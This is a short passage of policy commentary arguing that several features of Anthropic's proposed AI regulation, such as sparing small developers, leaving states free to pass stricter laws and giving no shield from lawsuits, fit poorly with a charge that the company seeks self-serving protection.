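Other parts of the plan fit the charge less well. Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that states should be free to pass stricter laws and that complying with a federal law should not protect companies from being sued. A company seeking protection would normally want neither. The waiting period would most disadvantage whichever company had the best new model, and in November 2026 that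 could well have been Anthropic.
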